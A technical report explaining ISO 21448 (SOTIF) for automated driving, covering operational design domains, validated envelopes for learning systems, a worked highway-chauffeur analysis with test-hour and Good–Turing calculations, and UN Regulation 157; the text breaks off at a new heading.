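# ISO 21448 (SOTIF): keeping a learning driving system within the conditions it was validated for

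## What SOTIF, an operating domain and a validated envelope are

ISO 21448 is an international standard for road vehicles that addresses danger from a car that is in working order but whose sensing, decisions or specification are not good enough for the situation it meets. Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, means freedom from unreasonable risk of this kind. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, in 2022. ISO now lists it as due for revision. The standard applies where safety depends on complex sensors and algorithms to detect and interpret a vehicle's surroundings, in systems ranging from emergency braking to self-driving cars. It does not cover airbags or stability control, because engineers already have trusted methods for them.

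A car is driving itself along a city street on a winter afternoon. The low sun shines straight into its front camera, and a pedestrian is crossing ahead. The camera works, the computer runs its software exactly as the developers wrote it, and the brakes would stop the car if they received the command. But the pedestrian is not visible in the bright part of the image, so the software reports a clear road and the car keeps its speed. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) describes nearly the same scene, with winter light, a low sun over the road and a pedestrian walking from left to right. Direct glare over-exposes the image and degrades the vision algorithms, according to *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), and sunlight reflected from a wet road can hide lane markings in the same way.

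### Faults and insufficiencies

An older standard, ISO 26262, published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers functional safety. This means protection against hazards caused by malfunctions in the electronics, such as a dead sensor or a programming error that makes software depart from its specification. ISO 26262 would apply to the winter street case if the camera had failed.

The low-sun case does not belong under ISO 26262, because nothing malfunctioned. ISO (2022) explains that the older standard assumes the intended functionality is safe and addresses departures from it. In the low sun, each part did what its makers intended, but that was not enough to make the system safe. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes functional safety as inward-looking and SOTIF as outward-looking. One of its examples is a camera blinded by the sun, a limitation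 that no repair would remove.

ISO covers design oversights, such as failing to account for glare, in a separate standard because they call for different measures than faults do, though it accepts that such an oversight could also be called a fault. Testing against the specification will expose a programming error, but a system whose specification never mentioned low sun will pass the same test, so engineers have to look for the missing situation. ISO also notes that machine learning makes this harder. A neural network learns to recognise pedestrians through training, not from a rule that someone wrote down, so a missed pedestrian may not violate any written requirement.

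Deliberate attacks on a vehicle's software come under a third standard, ISO/SAE 21434. SOTIF does cover misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver trusting an assistance system too much.

### From triggering condition to harm

ISO calls the gap or limit in the car a functional insufficiency and recognises two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is something the developers left out or described incompletely. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of a car that cannot predict the movements of pedestrians behind parked vehicles, because its specification lacks the concept of a hidden area where a pedestrian might be. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's range or a processor's speed. The winter street may involve both, if the camera works poorly in strong contrast and nobody wrote a requirement about low sun.

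An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is a specific condition of the driving scenario (the 2019 version said "triggering event"). *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes a cruise control system whose radar has too narrow a field of view. The narrow view is harmless on a straight road, but on a curve the radar detects a slower car ahead late, so the system brakes late and a rear-end collision follows.

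For the winter street the chain runs as follows:

1. Low sun enters the lens while a pedestrian is in the bright part of the image. This is the triggering condition.
2. It activates the insufficiency in the camera and detection software, which pass on a list of objects with the pedestrian missing. ISO's name for such a result from one element of the system is an output insufficiency.
3. If no other element, such as a radar, makes up for the omission, the vehicle as a whole behaves hazardously: it does not brake.
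4. Harm follows if someone is in the way and nobody gains control of the situation in time.

The last step depends on more than the car, since the pedestrian may jump back or a driver may brake. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard on a motorway. This may cause a crash if a lorry is close behind, but only a fright if the road behind is empty. Where a driver is supposed to supervise, a second chain of events can run alongside the first. The driver dozes off, and another condition activates an insufficiency in the camera that should detect this. The accident then requires both triggering conditions and the sleeping driver to occur together.

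No developer can remove every such chain, and the standard requires only the absence of *unreasonable* risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable when it is unacceptable by the moral standards of the society concerned. The developer turns this into an acceptance criterion, such as at most one accident in a certain number of kilometres, with the number taken from traffic statistics. The developer then sets a validation target, which is a result that would support the claim that the criterion is met, such as an endurance run of a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

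### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

The driver's role depends on the level of driving automation, on a scale from the engineering society SAE International that ISO adopts. At Level 0, the driver does everything. At Level 1, the driver and the system share control of steering and speed. At Level 2, the system controls both, but the driver must still watch the road. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the whole driving task while it is active and is called an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 system may hand the task back to a user, who has to be ready for it. A Level 4 system provides its own fallback by bringing the vehicle to a safer state when it cannot continue, perhaps by stopping at the roadside. A Level 5 system does the same but has no limit on where and when it can drive.

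Driving automation systems at levels 1 to 4 each have a limited operational design domain, or ODD, which ISO defines as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". ISO adds that "designed" here means "specified". The conditions can concern place, time, weather or the vehicle, including its speed and what its sensors can perceive. A developer might declare an ODD of motorways with separated carriageways, in daylight, without snow, up to a certain speed. Published taxonomies help developers list such conditions systematically. Under ISO's terminology, a driver who switches the system on outside its ODD misuses it, whether or not the car can prevent this.

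### Declared, tested and mastered conditions

An ODD is the developer's declaration of the conditions in which the system can operate. Almost any ODD that includes daytime driving includes low sun, so the car in the winter street was within its ODD. To understand what went wrong, one has to distinguish the conditions the developer declared from those it tested, and both from the conditions in which the model actually performs well.

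*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) includes a diagram of nested regions. The outermost region, W, is everything the system could ever encounter. W contains C, the ODD, and C contains M, the part of the ODD that the trained model covers. The part of C outside M exists because the training data were too thin or contained errors. M also has holes, labelled B, where the model's structure or training process left it with a wrong answer.

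One example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside C. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside C but probably outside M. A sign that the model failed to learn, because its developers tuned the training for the best overall score, falls into one of the holes. At Level 5, C and W are the same.

An input is "out of distribution" if it is unlike the data the model was trained and tested on. The diagram shows that such an input can lie well within the ODD. A car may confirm that the road, weather and speed are all permitted and still encounter something its model cannot handle.

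The diagram has no separate outline for test evidence, and one has to add it, because testing can miss good and bad performance alike. The combinations look like this for an imagined European car:

| Situation | In the declared ODD | Tested | Model performs well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in even daylight | yes | amply | yes |
| Pedestrian against low sun | yes | hardly | no |
| Rare sign that the model happens to read correctly | yes | no | yes |
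| Partly hidden sign that the model misread on the test track | yes | yes | no |
| Chinese sign | no | no | unlikely |

The misread sign in the fourth row is less worrying because the developer knows about it and can change the system or narrow the ODD. The developer has no basis for telling whether the system will succeed or fail in low sun or with the rare sign. Such gaps are easy to leave. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) examined 1,000 urban driving images, of which automatic tagging marked three for glare or backlight. That is too few for an average score to reveal that a camera fails in low sun.

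### The validated envelope as a pair

A developer can therefore defend only the claim that evidence shows one version of the system to have acceptable risk under particular conditions, which is narrower than "the car is safe in its ODD". ISO's vocabulary has no term for this combination of version and conditions, so this report calls it the *validated envelope*.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, approves its releases in this form. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes a review against twelve criteria, ranging from simulated collision avoidance to cybersecurity. The review takes place at discrete points in time and ends in approval of a specific configuration for a specific deployment. The configuration includes the hardware and software on a particular vehicle platform. The deployment includes the ODD, the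 cities and the fleet size, with a ceiling on mileage.

Cities and mileage may seem odd items in a safety claim about a machine. They are there because risk depends on how often each condition occurs as well as on how the system copes with it. In simplified form:

R = Σ p(c) × r(c)

Here c is a kind of condition, p(c) is the share of driving that happens in it, and r(c) is the rate of harm for this version of the system in it. The validated envelope is the claim, supported by evidence, that R stays below the acceptance criterion.

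The claim can fail even if no single condition is new and the ODD stays the same. Suppose a version causes 1 collision per million kilometres in ordinary light and 20 in low sun, and that low sun makes up 1% of its driving. Then R is 0.99 + 0.20, or 1.19, which meets a criterion of 1.3. If the same cars move to a city where low sun makes up 3% of driving, R rises to 0.97 + 0.60, or 1.57, and the criterion is no longer met. Favarò and colleagues point out that a given range of rainfall can likewise be in scope for two cities and still affect the remaining risk differently in each.

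R can also exceed the criterion if the cars stay in the first city but the model changes. Suppose a new version is better in ordinary light, at 0.9 collisions per million kilometres, but worse in low sun, at 50. R becomes 0.89 + 0.50 = 1.39, which again exceeds the criterion, although the new version does better in 99% of driving. A system can therefore leave its validated envelope through a change in either the conditions or the system itself. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that a claim about a deployed system "can lapse without an obvious failure", and lists causes of both kinds, including wider operating domains, replaced sensors, fine-tuning and learning in service.

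The formula implies more precision than anyone has. Favarò and colleagues state that risks from such different sources cannot yet be added up in a fully quantitative way, and Waymo's decision rests on judgement across the twelve criteria. People can also disagree about what counts as a new version. In practice, evidence carries over between versions, although on the strictest reading changing a single parameter would end the claim and require all testing to be repeated. Waymo uses road data from earlier configurations where these remain relevant to the new one's behaviour. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* would accept targeted tests for minor changes, after an analysis of what the change could affect. Reusing evidence in these ways is reasonable as long as someone knows what changed between versions.

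### Frozen, retrained and self-adjusting models

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a frozen model keeps the parameters it had at approval. The French expert in a UN working party on vehicle automation welcomed the principle that developers should validate software and then freeze it, according to session notes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. But the conditions in which a frozen model operates still change. Towns rebuild junctions and new kinds of vehicle appear. Hodge and colleagues also point out that an ageing sensor mount can vibrate more, which can shift the images that reach the model.

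The usual response is to retrain the model centrally. Developers gather new data, train and test a new version, and send it to the vehicles over the air. The whole fleet can then run one identifiable version, so it is clear which system the envelope describes. The new version still needs its own evidence. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) warns that even benign updates can have severe side effects, such as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones. Complete revalidation is often impractical because it takes too much computing power or time, or because training data is missing.

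Developers therefore release updates in stages. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends a fixed set of regression tests to check that the system keeps its old abilities, then a trial in which the update does not yet have full authority over the system and the previous version is ready to be restored. Waymo introduces releases gradually across its fleet and cities, with extra monitoring at the start. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) reports that ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, requires any modified AI system to be approved again before it returns to operation.

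With an on-device update, there is no central release, and each vehicle changes its own model using the data it collects while driving. Two cars that leave the factory with the same parameters will differ after a week if one has driven in coastal fog and the other on sunny motorways. The fleet then has as many versions as cars, and the developer has tested none of them in its present state. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) objects that safety would depend on how each owner uses the car, and prefers regular offline learning and updates, modelled on Germany's periodic vehicle inspections. In the UN working party, the expert from the International Telecommunication Union advised considering a general ban on online learning in automotive products.

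On-device updates are attractive because a car could adjust to unfamiliar light or weather on the spot, whereas a central release might arrive after the season has passed. But the system would then change at the same time as the conditions. *Towards Safe World Models* separates adaptation from "assurance renewal", which means finding out whether a changed system may inherit an earlier safety claim, and holds that successful adaptation is no evidence that it may. A car that teaches itself to find pedestrians while driving into low sun may become worse at finding them after dark, and only a test at night or on stored night images would reveal this.

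## ISO 21448 applied to a motorway driving system

A developer has to establish a system's validated envelope before anyone can tell whether the system has left it, and ISO 21448 sets out the work involved. Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) did much of this work for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*. They analysed how a generic "highway chauffeur" stays centred in its lane and changes lanes. This is a Level 3 system that drives on motorways and asks the user to take over when it reaches its limits. The system was not based on any carmaker's design, and the team ran no simulations or road tests, so many limits in the study are marked "TBD" (to be determined).

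The team used the 2019 version of the standard, written for automation Levels 1 and 2, where a driver watches the road. Its working clauses ran from specification (Clause 5) to release (Clause 12). In the 2022 edition, ISO extended the scope to all levels, reworked the definitions to clarify how hazards arise, and added Clause 13, which covers the period after users have started driving with the function. The study works through an example for Clauses 5 to 8 and surveys methods for Clauses 9 to 12, but does not cover Clause 13.

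The standard's clauses form a loop. *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) reproduces the standard's flowchart, in which the developer answers a few yes-or-no questions: whether the system responds acceptably to the triggering conditions, whether the risk from known scenarios is small enough, and whether an encounter with an unknown hazardous scenario is unlikely enough. If an answer is no, the developer changes the system under Clause 8 and then returns to the specification.

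### Specification and hazards (Clauses 5 and 6)

Clause 5 requires a description of what the system does, where it operates and what equipment it uses. The chauffeur drives on divided motorways with controlled access and clear lane markings, from standstill to about 130 km/h. It does not handle slip roads or junctions. It has a forward-facing camera, radar around the car, and satellite positioning with maps. Nine algorithms use the data from this equipment to detect the lane and other vehicles and to plan a path to steer.

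The description also lists each part's limitations. The camera has trouble with low contrast, and a film of water can block the radar. Ordinary satellite positioning is accurate to 2 to 5 metres, which may be more than the width of a lane. A SOTIF analysis has to start with specific sensor technologies because their limitations differ, whereas a functional safety analysis under ISO 26262 can start without naming any.

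The user is the main fallback, and the chauffeur must keep driving safely until the user is ready to take over. Becker and colleagues cite an estimate that this takes 10 to 15 seconds. At 130 km/h, the car covers between 360 and 540 metres in that time.

Clause 6 moves on to hazards. The team listed the commands that the chauffeur can issue, such as a change of lane or a request to take over, and looked for circumstances in which each would be unsafe. This produced four hazards:

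- The car leaves its lane or the road.
- It changes into a space that is occupied or obstructed.
- It fails to complete a lane change and drives between two lanes.
- It interferes with a more important safety system, such as emergency braking.

The severity of a hazard depends on where it occurs. Drifting out of an ordinary lane may cause a sideswipe, but if the lane is reversible, meaning its direction of traffic changes, the result may be a head-on crash.

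ISO 26262 grades each such event by severity, exposure and controllability. ISO 21448 requires only a check on whether the event could cause harm and whether the people involved could generally control it. The team cautiously assumed that the user of a Level 3 system is not paying attention, so they kept every event they examined for further analysis. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, object that the standard gives no reason for dropping exposure and reducing the other two factors to yes or no, and that an event can be controllable "in general" and still injure someone occasionally. The coarse check did little harm in the chauffeur's case because it excluded no events, but it leaves only the acceptance criterion to separate tolerable from intolerable risk.

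ISO accepts several rationales for that criterion. Under the French principle GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. ALARP requires the developer to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and a positive risk balance requires the system to prevent more harm than it causes. Becker and colleagues want a minimum safety requirement in addition to such principles, because GAMAB could allow one hazard to become much worse as long as others improved, and ALARP could allow a dangerous system if no affordable remedy exists.

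Crash statistics can supply a number for the criterion. The study reports 43 lane-change crashes per billion vehicle miles on US highways, or about one in 390,000 hours at 60 miles per hour. The figure leaves out minor crashes not reported to the police, and the "highways" in the statistics may not match the roads in the chauffeur's ODD. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) suggests a separate ceiling for each class of severity, so that scraped doors and deaths are not counted together. A criterion can also be set without crash rates. ISO's 2021 draft compares an unwanted steering correction by a lane-keeping system with a gust of side wind, which drivers already handle.

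### Worn lane markings, from cause to remedy (Clauses 7 and 8)

Under Clause 7, the developer looks for the insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could produce these hazards. The chauffeur team worked forward from the known limits of each component and also from the surroundings, using a list of 210 scenario variables, many of them from a US database of fatal crashes. The crash records helped the team identify ways that other people drive badly. The team found 81 triggering conditions, of which 59 concern sensors, algorithms and other system limits, and 22 concern the user.

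The second group includes misuse. ISO calls misuse direct if it can itself trigger hazardous behaviour, and indirect if it leaves the driver unable to control hazardous behaviour that has another cause. Falling asleep is an example of indirect misuse. The standard does not cover deliberate abuse, such as fixing a false hand to the steering wheel.

One of the 59 conditions is lane markings that are too faint, small or worn for the camera to detect. Such markings can cause the car to leave its lane or end up between two lanes. The ODD requires clear markings, so the car should not be driving there for long, but it relies largely on the same camera to detect when the markings are no longer clear.

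The condition covers a family of situations. The team's examples include raised studs in place of paint, a change from asphalt to concrete, and short markings at roadworks. The 2019 version gave no guidance on how finely to divide such families. Its examples ranged from broad ones, such as "special road conditions" that produce radar echoes, to narrow ones, such as heavy woollen coats that affect ultrasonic sensors.

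Clause 8 lists the remedies: modify the system, restrict its function, hand authority to someone else, or counter foreseeable misuse. Several of the study's 126 example measures apply to worn lane markings. The developer can specify the contrast, width and visible share of a marking at which the lane algorithm must still work, and can have the algorithm also use kerbs, barriers and road edges. The developer can also restrict the function by forbidding lane changes whenever confidence in the lane model is below a threshold. The study gives 98% confidence, with a one-second grace period, as an illustration.

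Another measure allows the chauffeur to follow the vehicle ahead for a limited time when it cannot see the markings. But the vehicle ahead may swerve, change lanes or take an exit, and the chauffeur would follow it out of the lane. The study lists this as a separate triggering condition, so a remedy for worn markings can lead to the same hazard in another way.

To close that route, the team proposes comparing the path of the vehicle ahead with the lane boundaries in the road model. If the two disagree by more than a set distance for more than a set time, the chauffeur hands over to the user. But the road model may itself misplace the lane when markings and landmarks are unclear, which the study lists in another entry. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that redundancy counts as safety evidence only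 after an analysis has shown that the channels do not share failure modes. Here the channels may well share one, unless an accurate map supports the road model.

During a handover, warnings escalate, and the time allowed for the user to take over depends on how attentive they seem. When the lane model cannot find the lane boundaries, the system rates the user one level less attentive than measured. If nobody takes over in time, perhaps because the user is asleep or ill, the chauffeur moves out of traffic, stops, selects park and switches on the hazard lights. When the handover follows a loss of the lane boundaries, the chauffeur has to find the shoulder on that same road, so the developer needs separate evidence that it can.

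Becker and colleagues give a formula for whether all this is enough:

F ≥ P₁ × [P₂ × P₃ + (1 − P₂) × P₄]

F is the tolerable value, and P₁ is the probability of meeting a triggering condition that requires a takeover. P₂ is the probability that the system fails to detect its own unintended behaviour and gives no alert. P₃ is the probability that the driver fails to rescue the situation without an alert, and P₄ is the probability that the driver fails to do so with one.

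Suppose the system misses 1 case in 100, an unwarned driver fails half the time and a warned driver fails 2% of the time. The bracketed term is then 0.005 + 0.0198, or about 0.025, and warned drivers account for four-fifths of it. Halving the missed cases would reduce the total by about a tenth, while halving the failures of warned drivers would reduce it by 40%. Different values could reverse these priorities, and the study notes that data for all four probabilities are hard to obtain. The formula also assumes that the probabilities are independent.

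### Turning a criterion into a test (Clause 9)

Clause 9 requires a strategy for verification and validation, with targets that would show the acceptance criterion to be met. If the criterion limits severe injuries, testing it directly would mean driving until the absence of severe injuries became convincing. Annex C of the standard therefore works back from harm to the behaviour that can cause it. Putze and colleagues and Betschinske and colleagues both reproduce the equation:

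A = R × P(E) × P(C) × P(S)

A is the tolerable rate of harm, and R is the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour. P(E) is the probability that the behaviour occurs where it could hurt someone. P(C) is the probability that nobody then controls the situation, and P(S) is the probability that the result is as severe as the criterion specifies. Each probability is conditional on the step before it.

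This example uses invented values for the chauffeur leaving its lane. Society tolerates severe harm from this cause at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, or once in 100 million hours. Something is in the car's way in one departure in ten, people fail to regain control in one in ten of those cases, and one in ten of the resulting crashes is severe. The three factors multiply to 0.001, so the tolerable rate of lane departures is 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 100,000 hours.

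The next step is to find how much driving would support that figure. Annex C assumes that hazardous behaviour follows a Poisson distribution, which means that events occur independently and at a constant average rate. The probability of seeing none in τ hours is then e^(−Rτ). A developer who wants 95% confidence chooses τ so that a car exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through without an event:

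τ = −ln(0.05) / R = 3.0 / 10⁻⁵ ≈ 300,000 hours

A hundred test cars driving eight hours a day would reach the target in just over a year. Without the three factors, the target would be 300 million hours, which would take the same cars more than a thousand years.

The 95% means that a car at the limit would pass by luck one time in twenty, and a worse car less often. It is not the probability that the car is safe. Good cars often fail the test too. One that leaves its lane half as often as the limit allows has a 78% chance of failing, and one that leaves it a tenth as often as allowed still fails about one time in four.

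Betschinske and colleagues rule out extending a test after a failure, because this gives the car a second chance to pass. A test designed from the start to allow one event needs about 474,000 hours. If a developer plans for no events, sees one and then extends the test to 474,000 hours, the probability that a car at the limit passes rises from 5% to 7.6%. Depending on how severe the behaviour could have been, the developer must instead modify the system and then start a new test.

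Whether the system passes depends as much on the factors of 0.1 as on how it drives. If the developer assumes, as the chauffeur team did, that no driver is available, and does not rely on anyone else to prevent the crash, P(C) becomes 1. The tolerable rate of lane departures then falls to 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the test grows to 3 million hours.

Putze and colleagues find three faults in the equation as the annex presents it. First, each probability should depend on all the earlier steps, not just the one before it. Second, the equation treats a single hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm and their contributions add up. If each of the chauffeur's four hazards came from a behaviour that just met the 10⁻⁵ limit, with the same three factors, severe harm would occur at four times the tolerable rate. Third, the annex takes the factors as known from field data, but they depend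 on the system. A car that may drive only in traffic jams, or that chooses motorways over other roads, spends more time behind lorries and is more exposed to whatever falls off them. These faults are good reasons to require evidence for each factor, but they don't invalidate the method. Putze and colleagues themselves propose a longer sum over all the known chains of events.

The draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that Level 3 systems need about as much real-world test driving as current Level 2 systems. For higher levels of automation, the calculation above gives more test driving than any developer could do. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce this test driving, including simulated driving and statistical methods that reuse earlier knowledge. They found that all ten had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on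 real roads.

### Known scenarios (Clause 10)

The standard sorts scenarios into four areas according to whether the developer knows of them and whether they are hazardous. For the chauffeur they might look like this:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2: worn markings, before any remedy | Area 1: fresh white paint on dry asphalt |
| **Unknown** | Area 3: a temporary marking that nobody on the team has thought of and the camera misreads | Area 4: an unfamiliar marking that the camera happens to read correctly |

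Analysis and testing move scenarios from the unknown row to the known row, and remedies move them from Area 2 to Area 1. Nobody has to search for Area 4 scenarios, though many will turn up during the search for Area 3 scenarios.

Clause 10 deals with Area 2, the known hazardous scenarios. The developer tests sensing, planning and actuation separately and then the whole car, and shows that the remaining risk from these scenarios meets the criterion. Adee explains that, in addition, no single known scenario may lead to unreasonable risk. For example, the chauffeur's radar may fail to detect thin vehicles such as motorcycles. A car that regularly changed lanes into motorcyclists would be unacceptable even if its average risk over all traffic were very low.

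A developer can produce known conditions at will, which shortens testing. Annex C allows the developer to split the rate of hazardous behaviour into the frequency of a triggering condition and the probability of the behaviour when that condition is present. Suppose the chauffeur meets badly worn markings once in ten hours. To stay within 10⁻⁵ departures per hour, it may leave its lane in at most one in 10,000 such encounters, and about 30,000 encounters without a departure would support that at 95% confidence. Those encounters would again take 300,000 hours on public roads, but 500 hours on a test track with one encounter a minute.

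The saving is smaller if "once in ten hours" is itself an estimate, because its possible error adds to that of the track test. The estimate and the test then each need 97.5% confidence to give 95% overall, which raises the number of encounters to about 37,000. The light, surface and wear also have to vary as they do on real roads, because 37,000 passes over the same strip of faded paint would mostly repeat one observation.

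A passed test can also mislead. Becker and colleagues describe a road with extra markings, where a car may follow the right line either because it recognised the lane or by chance. A tester who sees only the car's path cannot tell which, and also needs the system's internal confidence values. In *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, its summary of a draft of the standard, the automotive standards body ASAM says that ISO does not explain how to combine simulation with test tracks and real driving, although the combination is crucial. Developers must work that out and justify it themselves.

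### Unknown scenarios (Clause 11)

Clause 11 concerns Area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios. Adee distinguishes several ways a scenario can be unknown. The developer may know the condition but not how the system will respond to it, or may not know the condition at all. Familiar conditions may also combine into an unfamiliar one, as when dense traffic also hides vehicles from view.

The standard requires evidence that the remaining risk from these scenarios meets the acceptance criterion. It does not require a complete list of them, because nobody could supply one. Suitable methods include randomised inputs, tests of extreme cases and long drives on public roads. The specialists whom Becker and colleagues interviewed combine these methods. For example, a road test may reveal an unexpected mixture of rain and light. Engineers can then test that mixture with a car cutting in, without waiting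 for the combination to occur on a real road.

The 300,000-hour calculation already covers unknown conditions. An observer can see that the car has left its lane without knowing why, so a test without a departure puts an upper bound on the total rate of departures from all causes present during the driving, including unidentified ones. It does not show how many unidentified causes remain.

For that there is an estimate which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose the test fleet records 2,000 events in which some condition disturbed the system, and engineers sort them by type. Some types, such as low sun, occur hundreds of times, and 40 types occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next event will be of a type not yet seen is the number of types seen once divided by the number of events:

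40 / 2,000 = 2%

The probability that an event picked at random from the 2,000 is one of the 40 whose type does not appear among the other 1,999 is 40 in 2,000. The probability that the next event on the road is of a type not yet seen is about the same. With a sample of this size, chance could move the estimate by up to about one percentage point either way.

If the 2,000 events came from 20,000 hours of driving, one disturbance occurs every ten hours and a new type appears about every 500 hours. New types are appearing far too often to claim that the search is over, but the risk from them may still be tolerable, because most disturbances only lower the system's confidence for a moment. If one new disturbance in a thousand made the car leave its lane, the unseen types would contribute 2 × 10⁻⁶ departures per hour, a fifth of the tolerable rate. However, that fraction has to be estimated from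 the types already seen, and the unseen ones could be more likely to cause a departure.

The estimate also depends on how broadly the engineers define each type of event. If they file raised studs, roadworks and concrete surfaces under "poor markings", few types will occur only once and the estimate will be low. It will reach 100% if they describe all 2,000 events in such detail that each is unique. Because there is no guidance on how finely to divide triggering conditions, a developer should fix the categories before counting.

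One objection to the whole exercise is that unknown risk cannot be measured, because nobody can assign a probability to something nobody has imagined. Adee calls this complete ignorance ontological uncertainty, and holds that it can never be entirely disregarded for automated vehicles in an open environment. The specialists in the chauffeur study agreed that a developer is unlikely to find every hazardous scenario. Most of them thought the process still lacked an answer to how much testing is enough.

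The objection is right about lists but overstated about measurement. The event-free test measures outcomes, and Good–Turing measures how fast new types turn up. Neither requires anyone to imagine the missing scenario. Searching recorded data can also reveal some unknown conditions. In a case study of vehicle detection by lidar, a laser-based sensor, Adee began with a model of conditions that experts had named, such as vehicles hidden behind others, and then added traffic density based on statistical tests of the data.

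The objection still holds for conditions that were absent from the test or much rarer in it than they will be later. For example, a temporary road marking that always makes the system leave its lane might appear once in a million hours of driving. A 300,000-hour test would miss it with a probability of 74%. Missing it would not invalidate the claim, because the marking would cause only 10⁻⁶ departures per hour, which is within the limit of 10⁻⁵. If road contractors then adopted the marking widely and the car met it once in 10,000 hours, the rate of lane departures would be at least ten times the limit, even though the test was valid and the car had not changed.

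Both calculations therefore assume an unchanged system and an unchanged mix of conditions. The Poisson model also assumes that events are independent, which is doubtful when a hundred test cars drive through the same snowstorm. Test routes need to sample the roads, seasons and traffic that customers will meet, because more hours on unrepresentative roads reduce the statistical error but not the bias.

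Changing the system has a similar effect. The chauffeur study notes that testing may have to start again after a remedy, because the remedy can introduce unknown hazardous scenarios. Following the vehicle ahead was such a remedy, though in that case the analysts happened to foresee the problem. The study also warns against confusing exploration with proof. If a drive meant to demonstrate safety keeps uncovering new hazardous scenarios, the developer has started the demonstration too early.

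### Release and observation in the field (Clauses 12 and 13)

Under Clause 12, reviewers examine the results of all the earlier steps and the argument that connects them, and recommend for or against release. For the chauffeur, the developers would have to explain why worn markings no longer pose an unreasonable risk, where the factors of 0.1 come from, and why the test routes represent the customers' roads.

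The standard leaves much for these reviewers to decide. Putze and colleagues observe that its binding requirements are few and abstract, and that the clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy all permit a purely qualitative treatment of risk. Two developers could follow the same process and produce very different evidence, so an outsider learns little from a statement that a car "complies with ISO 21448" without the criterion and the data behind it.

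Clause 13 requires the developer to define a process for observing the function in the field after release, evaluating possible SOTIF problems and resolving them. According to Betschinske and colleagues, one of its tasks is to check whether the estimate of remaining risk made at release was accurate.

Field data can test that estimate much more rigorously than any trial before release. Suppose 10,000 customers each use the chauffeur for 200 hours a year. The fleet covers 300,000 hours, the length of the test, in about eight weeks. Over a year it covers 2 million hours, in which a car that just meets the limit would leave its lane about 20 times. Forty departures would be very unlikely by chance, and would mean that the estimate was wrong at release or the rate had risen since.

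Lane departures are harder to count in customers' cars than in testing. A test car carries someone who notices when it leaves its lane, but in a customer's car, a departure that ends without a crash may leave no trace unless the developer has arranged to record it. Useful records would include how often the motorway chauffeur loses the lane markings, how long it follows other vehicles, how often those vehicles' path disagrees with the road model, and how many users fail to take over. An increase in lost markings could reveal a change in the roads before anyone is hurt.

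Some hazardous conditions will be discovered only at this stage, as robotaxi operators have learned through recalls. The developer then returns to Clause 8 and repeats the process with the new information. Adee doubts that the safety analyses are set up to use it. Engineers generally build a fault tree, a diagram of how causes combine into a failure, once and from expert knowledge, and seldom use test data to improve it. He also criticises the standard for not providing a feedback loop to add newly discovered triggering conditions to such analyses.

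A fix sent to the fleet also creates a new version of the driving system. If it involves retraining the lane-detection network, the developer has to show which of the 300,000 event-free hours still apply to the updated car. Fleet statistics from before the update cannot show this.

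## How UN vehicle rules define an operating domain

Nobody planned to sell the motorway chauffeur, so its analysts could define its ODD freely. A manufacturer that wants to sell such a system in Europe or Japan needs type approval, in which a public authority certifies a vehicle model against common regulations. Countries negotiate many of these regulations at the United Nations. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, was the first of them to cover a Level 3 system, and its operating domain is narrow enough to describe in a few sentences.

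### Automated lane keeping under Regulation 157

The system may drive only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. When the regulation took effect in January 2021, the system's top speed was 60 km/h, so it was useful mainly in traffic jams. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes.

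When the system reaches the end of its permitted conditions, it issues a takeover request. If the driver does not respond, the car begins to stop by itself, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and slows down, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s².

At 60 km/h, a car covers 167 metres in those ten seconds and another 35 while braking, or about 200 metres in all. At 130 km/h, the total is about 520 metres. At the higher limit, the system therefore has to detect the end of its domain half a kilometre ahead or be able to drive safely that far beyond it. It can use a map to anticipate the end of a motorway, but not the start of a hailstorm.

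The regulation gives figures for speed but not for weather. The surroundings must allow the system to operate, and the manufacturer has to work out which conditions do.

### From a description to conditions a car can check

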